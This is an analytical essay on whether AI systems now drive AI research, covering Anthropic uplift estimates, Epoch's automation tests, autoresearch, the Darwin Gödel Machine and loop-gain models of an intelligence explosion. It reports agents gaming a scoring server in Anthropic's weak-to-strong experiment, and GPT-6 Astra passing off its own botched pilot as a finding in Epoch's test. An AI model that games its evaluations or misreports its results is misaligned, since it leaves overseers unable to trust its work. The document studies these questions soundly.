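The argument depends on the assumption that a line of code today is equivalent to a line written before 2025. With β at one half, an uplift of two requires a fourfold increase in useful code, so the conclusion fails if more than half of today's code is padding. AI tends to write more lines for the same job. Among ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, it increased the lines per task by a factor between 1.2 and 2.6. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, allows for throwaway scripts, and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

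Researchers may also write code that contributes little to research. Kwa mentions colleagues who have AI build elaborate tools they would never have written by hand, and grants that people may do this because it is fun. But the model assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most advances research.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush finds an uplift of two plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. He thinks AI-written code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code as before. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it, so wordiness can't explain most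 of the rise. This is a fair reply to the point about wordiness, but the amount of low-value code could easily have grown in those months.

The estimate is also more sensitive to β than the table suggests. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, rather than half, eight times the code gives an uplift of exactly two. The eightfold figure covers everyone who contributes code, including people who build products and do no research.

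There are also reasons for a higher estimate. If AI made the other half of the job just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central figure, for coding agents alone, is about 2.5. An uplift of around two seems likely for Anthropic in mid-2026, though a somewhat lower figure would not be surprising. This doesn't mean AI progress at the company doubled in speed, because progress also depends on computing power.

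### Choosing the next step

Measures of code and uplift reveal little about who sets the direction of research. One Anthropic test comes close to measuring this. Anthropic collected real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a staff member and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the person took a detour that set the work back, showed various models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the person's next step was better.

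Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The percentages don't measure whether models choose better than researchers in general, since Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the person had chosen badly. It is more surprising that Opus 4.5 made the better suggestion in only about half of them. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If those rates held everywhere, Mythos Preview would make the better suggestion in more than half of all cases only if researchers chose badly about two-thirds of the time, and few research teams do.

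A model could still be very useful as an adviser if somebody can tell when to take its advice. The test doesn't measure that ability. It also covers only small decisions, such as what to check next in a debugging session. Deciding to abandon a whole project is a different kind of choice, with much more at stake and usually no quick way to see who was right. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying staff each time a company makes a major research decision, to record how AI was involved. Regular surveys like this would give a much better measure of AI's share of direction-setting.

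### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on a wider range of research tasks taken from its staff's regular work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. It grades the results against the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

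That doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may be meeting the easier criteria. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who trusted the write-up would have accepted a false result, and finding the mistake requires going back through the experiment.

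Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In October the models had done better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, for example, Fable 5.1 put too much information in its chart, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one.

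The test scores somewhat understate how useful AI is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Tasks that AI masters therefore drop out of the average. The scores are also for models working alone, and a draft that meets 65% of the criteria can still help a person, although someone has to find and fix its mistakes.

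### Who checks the results

This supports the researcher Zitong Yang's objection that people still have to choose what AI works on and check what it produces. Yang told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that the main gap is in checking. A system that can't tell whether its output is good may stop improving after one round, however much code it writes.

How serious this is depends on the task. A program can check whether a script runs faster, so no person has to. METR (2026) saw a substantial improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Automatic checks on ordinary code have improved too. Anthropic applied its automated reviewer to old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past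 incidents on its chatbot's website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer can catch some problems that people don't.

It is much harder to check whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to, as GPT-6 Astra's pilot showed. An Anthropic employee said that people currently come up with the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. If models also evaluate the results, people can check less of the work, and errors like those Epoch found could go unnoticed.

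### Where AI is already the main contributor

AI systems clearly write most of the code at Anthropic, and their share at Google had reached about half. Uplift at Anthropic has probably passed two, the halfway mark, although this depends on self-estimates and on Kwa's disputed assumption about the value of a line of code. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). There are too few figures on spending to tell whether AI systems account for most of it, and they could be doing most of the hours of work even if their share of spending were low.

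Premise 1 is true or nearly true of carrying out research at one leading company, but it is false of deciding what research to do, because people still make most of those decisions. The decisions take up a small part of the working week, so AI systems could do most of the work, measured in hours, without making any of them.

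## How research by one model produces a better next model

A laboratory could hand most of its research to AI systems without getting a next model that is better at research. Premise 2 holds only if the AI systems' work improves the next model and that improvement makes the model better at research. Most experiments test only one of these conditions.

### One turn of the retraining loop

In the retraining loop, a model's research changes how a laboratory trains the next model. In each cycle, someone proposes a change, tries it on a small model, judges the result and tests the change at a larger scale. The laboratory then trains the next model with the change and puts that model to work on research.

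An AI agent's change to a small language model in 2026 illustrates the early steps. The agent was running autoresearch, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's program for letting an AI system experiment on a language model's training code. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the agent noticed that one group of parameters had no regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters from growing too large. Skilled people had maintained the code for months and missed this. The agent added the penalty, trained the model for five minutes, and kept the change because the model's error had fallen.

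Large laboratories have plenty of research proposals. Anthropic reports that work with Claude has produced far more ideas than the company can pursue. People still choose which ones to pursue, and that choice matters more as the number of ideas grows.

AI systems already do most of the work of testing a change. At Anthropic, people set the goal but no longer need to supply the method. CORE-Bench, a public test of this skill, measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. In Anthropic's own coding sessions, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude.

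A result is easy to judge when only one number matters, as with the error in the experiments Karpathy's agent ran. Judging is harder for a frontier model, where a change that lowers the average error might also make the model worse at following instructions, or might look good only because of a lucky run. AI systems compute the scores and write up the results, but people usually decide which results to trust.

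People also decide which changes to test at large scale, because one large run can use as much compute as thousands of small ones. After that, much of the work is keeping the machines running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a short description of the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

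Designing a successor's training is a different task from repairing it. METR staff spent part of the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers there did describe "signs of life".

The last step, putting the successor to work, is the quickest because a company can switch its existing agents to the new model. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026.

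Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its model research and development Claude does. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. In about 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the share that Claude led was below 1% in February, and in August Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured. To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation, so the figures depend on Claude's assessment of its own role.

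### How gains return to research

A research result can contribute to later research in several ways, only some of which change a model's weights. In the table, "environments" are the automatically scored practice tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning, and "inference" means running a model after training.

| Route | What changes | Effect on weights | Benefit to later research |
|---|---|---|---|
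| Training code and architecture | The recipe for the next model | The successor gets different weights | The same compute produces a more capable model |
| Training data and environments | What the next model learns from | The successor gets different weights | The successor can do things its predecessor rarely managed |
| Tools around a fixed model | Instructions, memory, software and control code | None | The same model completes more tasks |
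| Faster inference | The cost and speed of running a model | Usually none | The laboratory can run more copies, or get results sooner |
| Chip design | The hardware | None | Training and experiments become cheaper |

The most direct way for one model to improve the next is to produce its training data. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly already happening with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A developer can let such a model attempt a problem many times, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the successor on them. The successor may then solve on the first attempt problems that its predecessor solved only occasionally.

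The result depends heavily on how accurately solutions are checked. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5 of 100 attempts, and the checking program accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept 5 correct solutions and about 5 wrong ones, so half of the new training data is wrong. If the successor still learns to solve 25 in 100, the same program will accept 25 correct solutions and about 4 wrong ones, giving the next model much cleaner data without any improvement to the checker. A model that solves only 1 in 100 would produce almost five accepted wrong solutions for every correct one, and the process might never start. Model-generated data can also pass unwanted traits from one model to the next.

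Better tools help immediately, without retraining, but the benefit may not outlast the model, because a procedure that helps a weak model stay on track can get in the way of a stronger one. When Anthropic told a group of research agents to work in a fixed order, first proposing an idea, then making a plan, then writing the code, they did much worse than agents that organised their own work.

Faster inference lets a laboratory do more research for the same money, even if its agents are no better at research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, with about a threefold reduction from better algorithms and the rest from better hardware. At that rate, a research project that costs $18,000 in agent time today would cost $4,500 next year and $1,125 the year after. By then, the laboratory could run 16 such projects for what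 one costs today. It could also spend the savings on generating more training data, which would change the successor's weights.

Chip design takes the longest to improve models, because a company has to manufacture and install the new chips first.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch (Karpathy, 2026) is a very simple version of the loop. It gives an agent a small language model that trains on a single chip. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result has improved, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again. The person edits only a file of instructions for the agent.

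In one two-day session, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, an important check because some of 700 changes are bound to look useful by luck. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time the larger model needed to match GPT-2's quality fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That is 11% less time, or an efficiency gain of 1.12 by Microsoft's measure, an average of about 0.6% per change.

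The five-minute limit probably affects what the agent finds. A separate 10.5-hour session reduced the model's error by 2.82%, and the biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Smaller batches allow more adjustments in five minutes, but a run that lasts for weeks might not benefit. The agent also tunes the code to the particular chip it runs on, as adlrocha points out.

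John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that such efforts have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, ABC News, 2026). His description fits 20 changes worth 0.6% each. Most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from small changes, so this is a weaker objection than it sounds.

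More seriously, the improvements don't reach the agent. The agent is a powerful commercial model, while the model it improves is roughly as capable as one from 2019 and couldn't run an experiment itself. After 700 experiments, the agent had a better program to work on and a longer record of what had failed, but its own abilities hadn't changed. The instruction file affects how well the agent does research, but Karpathy leaves it to people. Autoresearch therefore automates improvement toward a fixed target. It would become recursive if a company used the same method on the training code for the agent's successor.

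### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic has given each of its new models the same research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

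Anthropic says that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Opus 4's speedup was therefore slightly below what a person can achieve in a working day, and Mythos Preview's was far above it. The comparison would be more informative if it included how much computing time the models used or how far a person could get in a month.

The 52-fold speedup does not mean that Mythos Preview would make real training 52 times faster, as Anthropic itself warns. The multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and companies have already spent years optimising the code that trains their largest models. If 90% of the time in a real run goes to calculations that already use the chips as fully as possible, eliminating the other 10% would make the run only 11% faster.

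The rise from 3 to 52 is better evidence because every model starts from the same code and has the same goal. This comes close to the swap test for self-improving systems, in which an earlier and a later improver work on the same starting system. The later Claude models are much better at this kind of improvement.

However, the test doesn't show why newer models are better. Mythos Preview's ability might come from more compute, training data that people selected, or research by earlier Claude models. Each model also starts from the original slow code, so none builds on what the last one achieved. The test therefore supports half of premise 2, that newer models are better researchers, but doesn't show how much earlier models contributed to that.

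### Agents on the weak-to-strong problem

In its most ambitious published experiment, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train and supervise models that know more than they do. Researchers study this problem by training a strong model on examples labeled by a weak one, which often gets the labels wrong, and testing whether the strong model can learn to do better than the weak one.

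Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

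The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Their task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Wen and colleagues then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem. Each copy had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that scored its methods. Over five days, the agents worked a combined 800 hours and recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute and model fees.

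The contest wasn't quite even. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones, had far more working hours, and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. But $18,000 is not much for nearly solving a research benchmark, and the agents succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail.

People chose the problem and the scoring rules, and they also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training examples. In a comparison run in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without assigned directions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers.

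People also had to catch cheating. On a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding version, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues also tried limiting submissions, but this suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

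The methods only partly carried over to new problems. The agents' best method, developed on chatbot answers, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The coding result was still about twice what the best human-tuned method achieved. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method first measures which of two answers the untrained student prefers, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. It compares these preferences with the teacher's labels to estimate where the teacher is likely to be wrong, trains the student on the corrected labels, and then uses the trained student to correct the labels again. The gain on Sonnet 4 was half a point, which could easily have been chance. The untrained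 model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for them in too simple a way.

Anthropic's summary calls the method tested in production the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, well below the best method's 97%. The production test is therefore weak evidence about how the best method would perform on a large model. It does suggest that agents tend to find methods suited to the particular models and data they work with.

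The experiment improved a small Qwen student model and left the agents themselves unchanged, so it was not recursive. Anthropic chose this problem partly because a solution could also improve the agents. A student that reliably outperforms its teacher's labels could learn to judge work that is hard to score, such as a research plan, which would make it a better research agent. That would require a method that works on Claude, and the one method the researchers tried on Claude did not help.

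### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to recursion in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, because their agent worked on itself. They started with a simple coding agent built around a language model with fixed weights. The agent studied records of tasks it had failed, then proposed and made a change to its own code. The program tested each new version on coding tasks and added those that still worked to an archive. It picked agents from this archive to produce the next ones, including some that were not the current best, since a mediocre version can lead to a good one later.

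Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark for fixing real bugs in open-source software. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. Much of the gain remained when the researchers swapped in a different underlying language model.

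A comparison run makes this unusually good evidence of recursion. In that run, the original agent made all the changes to later versions, so improvements in those versions could not help produce further ones. The agents improved less than they did in the run where improved agents made the changes. The improved agents were therefore better at making the next improvement, as well as at the test.

The result depends on the overlap between the task and the skills the agent needs to improve itself. An agent that gets better at editing software will also get better at editing itself, because it is software. An agent that got better at chemistry wouldn't necessarily get better at improving itself. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing from it, and the agents couldn't change either. The model's weights stayed fixed, so all the gains came from the tools around it.

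### Gains in real training runs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, has changed how Google trains its own models. In this system, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster methods of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, and with improvements to circuits in production chips.

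Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one important operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the operation took up only about a twentieth of that time. Because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, a model helped shorten the training of its own successors, a loop that autoresearch lacks.

The 1% saving in training time was a small gain. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it rises by about 0.3% a day, so the saving equals a little more than three days of ordinary progress. The saving also does not show that the next Gemini was better at proposing programs. Google could have used it to train a slightly better model, or just to finish a little earlier.

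In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it described as "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff had used early versions of the model to debug the training run, manage deployment and analyse test results. A model can thus contribute to its own development before its training is complete, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a new generation.

This is a company's account of its own product, not an experiment. No second team trained the same model without the help, so the size of the contribution is unknown. Some of the work, such as managing deployment, would make the release smoother without making the model better at research.

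### Which gains make a better researcher

An improvement in general training efficiency very probably helps with later research. If a company needs less compute to reach a given capability, it can train a more capable model with the compute it already has, and research uses much the same coding and reasoning skills as the rest of a model's work. An improvement that only makes a model better at predicting which chatbot answers people like might not help at all. Gains in coding fall between these two, because they help with research only to the extent that it consists of writing and running code.

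Nearly all the published experiments have clear scores, because agents can then work without waiting for a person. This favours research on speed, error rates and coding tests. The successor may get much better at those things while its choice of research problems improves slowly or not at all. The loop would then do least to improve the work that people still do. Anthropic's agents got around this by running so many experiments that they found good ideas without much sense of which ones were promising, but that works only where a reliable score identifies the good ones.

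At the leading companies, both parts of premise 2 are probably true to some extent. Thickstun notes that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. At Anthropic, Claude now writes most of the code, and newer Claude models have done better than older ones at research tasks with clear goals. Anthropic's index also supports this, although some of the rise from under 1% to 26% may reflect staff learning to delegate more. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told the Associated Press that companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps that earlier efforts failed to produce.

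None of the experiments measured how much a frontier model's research, when used to train its successor, improved the successor's ability to do research. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, but it changed only an agent's tools. Estimates of the loop gain (how much further improvement each improvement causes) therefore have to be indirect.

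## When the feedback is strong enough to be the main source of progress

Premise 3 is that feedback from AI research adds more to progress than growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. Nobody has published a direct measurement of the loop gain at a frontier laboratory, but economists can split it into factors that are easier to estimate. They start from an equation in Charles Jones's 1995 paper on how research drives economic growth.

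### Research by people alone

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write Jones's equation as

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, I is the amount of research going into it, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when more people work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same number of researchers can achieve.

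Growth therefore slows if the staff stays constant. It stays steady only if research input grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which happens when λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A. Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research, or r. On a steady path, r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research input. If research input triples every year, A also triples every year when r is 1, but grows about 1.7-fold a year when r is 0.5.

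### Adding AI researchers

Once AI systems do research, the research input depends partly on A. Ord works through the simplest case, in which AI systems do all the research and A measures how much work they can do with a given amount of compute. If the compute stays the same, doubling A doubles the AI workforce, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r is above one.

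*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, and so 2 months. Each doubling lets the same compute run twice as many AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and if the number of papers needed keeps growing at that rate, every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

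Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles. In the faster case, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so the example has to stop being realistic before then.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, even though each doubling would take 35% longer than the last.

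Ord points out that the simplest case covers growth in the supply of AI labour but not in intelligence. AI systems could also use their research to become smarter, so he regards the result as something of a lower bound.

### The loop gain as a product

AI systems don't yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by writing the loop gain as the product of three factors:

loop gain = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

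Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research is the r from Jones's equation, with algorithmic efficiency as A. Research effort here is a single quantity that combines people's work, AI systems' work and experimental compute.

The response of research effort is how much research effort grows when AI systems become more capable but the company's staff and chips stay the same. The response of capability is how much better a model gets when its developers use better algorithms but no more training compute.

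The gain is the product of these factors, and it measures how much further improvement an initial improvement produces after one pass through the loop. If the gain is 0.5, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to better models, which do enough extra research to improve the algorithms by another 0.5%. Progress keeps accelerating without more outside inputs only if the gain is above one. In Ord's simplest case, where AI does everything and the workforce doubles whenever efficiency does, the last two factors multiply to one, so the gain is r.

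### An estimate of about 0.6

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, according to a 2024 estimate, and the leading laboratories' staff and chips grew at about the same rate.

Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The figure comes from data on training compute, so they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

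The remaining factor, x, is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on the index. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

which holds when x is above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from one to the other increased its research effort by 15%.

The best available estimate of x is lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show any uplift from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In the poll about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers reported a roughly fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, so x is about 0.09 and the gain is a little under 0.6. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then lead to a further improvement of about 50%.

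Cunningham and colleagues think an uplift of four is very likely too high. The table shows the same calculation for other values, with the gains calculated before rounding.

| Uplift over the 16 points | x | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| 3.4 | 0.077 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| 11.7 | 0.154 | 1.00 |

An uplift of around two, which is more likely for Anthropic in mid-2026, gives a gain of less than 0.3. Even an uplift of four could give the same result, because it applies only to researchers' output, and research effort also includes experimental compute. If labour and experiments each account for half of research effort, quadrupling labour productivity only doubles the total.

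The return to research is at least as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the survey, the return is about 2.1 instead of 1, and an uplift of four gives a gain of about 1.2. At 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate, the gain is about 0.2. The available data are therefore consistent with both very weak feedback and a gain already above one, although most of the plausible combinations are below one.

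Company spending offers a partial check on x. A company that spends its research budget well will divide it so that an extra dollar achieves the same whichever input it buys. The share spent on running AI researchers then indicates how much research effort depends on them. By this method, x is that share multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects how far a more capable model can replace extra copies of a weaker one.

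For x to be 0.09, the company would have to spend between 30% and 60% of its research budget on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on this share but assume it is still low. Part of the mismatch could come from the multiplier, which relies on a 2023 study of much older models. Even so, the mismatch is another reason to think that 0.6 is too high.

### Why the gain is probably rising

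The estimate of 0.09 is an average over 16 points, and the later points were probably worth more to researchers than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The earliest models could barely write a paragraph, so making them somewhat better didn't help researchers.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it may still be small. But if OpenAI is allocating its compute sensibly, its research now depends far more on the quality of its models than it did at the beginning of the year.

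Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also conclude that gains from automation haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this conclusion, so it isn't independent evidence.

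### Main driver above one half, self-sustaining above one

A gain below one can still make progress much faster. If growth in staff and other outside research inputs improves algorithms by some amount, the improved models add G times that amount, where G is the loop gain. The improvements they make add G² times the original amount, and so on. If the factors stay constant and training compute is fixed, growth eventually settles at

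total growth = growth from outside inputs + G × total growth

total growth = growth from outside inputs ÷ (1 − G)

With a gain of G, the feedback multiplies growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − G). The growth rate doubles at a gain of 0.5, and becomes 2.5 times as high at 0.6 and ten times as high at 0.9. Without the feedback, a fraction G of total growth would disappear. By this measure, the feedback is the main driver of algorithmic progress once the gain exceeds 0.5.

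The result also holds for effective compute when training compute is growing, provided that extra compute improves AI researchers as much as better algorithms do. More training compute then produces better AI researchers, who find better algorithms, so the feedback multiplies growth from compute and growth from algorithms by the same factor.

The full effect takes time to develop. In Jones's equation with λ and β both equal to one, suppose that outside research inputs triple every year and that a loop with a gain of 0.6 suddenly starts running. Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year at first. The growth rate rises to about sixfold a year after one year and more than tenfold after two, and eventually levels off at nearly sixteenfold.

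If the company then stopped adding people and chips, the rate would fall below fourfold within a year and keep falling. Feedback between one half and one is therefore the main driver of progress, but sustaining the rate still requires growing outside inputs, so progress could slow soon after investors stopped paying for expansion.

If the gain is above one, the formula no longer applies, because each round of improvement is larger than the last and the sum grows without limit. Acceleration then sustains itself for as long as the gain stays above one. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition than feedback being the main driver of progress.

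As with researcher uplift, shares attributed this way can add up to more than 100%. At a gain of 0.6, removing the feedback would cut growth by 60%, but freezing the outside inputs would eventually eliminate nearly all growth. Removing the feedback is the more relevant test because Premise 3 is about how much the feedback adds compared with what outside inputs would achieve without it.

When the gain is constant and above one, A reaches infinity at a definite date in the equations. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equations. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, progress speeds up forever but A stays finite at every date. He also finds that A can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes, shrinks towards zero.

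### Estimates that assume full automation

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. The gain is then r, which they estimate from past research by people. They draw mainly on work by Erdil and colleagues, whose central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for chess programs. Estimates for other software range from 1.1 for linear programming, an optimisation method, to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

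Eth and Davidson make several rough adjustments to get from these to a figure for AI software in general. Counting the gains from better post-training, as well as those from better training algorithms, might double r. Counting new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, which probably accounts for some of their progress, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed number of chips. This range extends well to either side of 1, and the adjustments behind it are mostly judgment.

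The underlying data are also weak. Erdil and colleagues explain that the amount of research is hard to define. For chess, one could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The smaller group can grow much faster because it starts from so few people, and faster growth in research input lowers the estimate of r. They also found that, in many cases, no measure of research input predicted progress significantly better than assuming that research had no effect. Presumably research does have an effect, and the data are too noisy to show it.

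Chan, Winter and colleagues rely on a later analysis of three areas of AI research, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that at these values, progress after full automation would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if nothing else slowed it. The 90% ranges for r extend below one in two of the three areas.

The calculation also uses a λ of 1.4, which would mean doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Most versions of Jones's model rule this out. If λ were one and r were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the value of λ, but it does depend on r staying above one.

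*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic result. Its model adds feedback from research in other sectors and from the money that a growing economy can put into further research. In a simple simulation where AI systems do all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years.

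Cunningham and colleagues include similar economic loops in an extended version of their model. A more capable AI system earns more money, which buys more chips for training its successors and for running experiments. Progress could then accelerate even if the loop through algorithms had a gain below one. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, which is one reason their estimate of the current gain excludes them.

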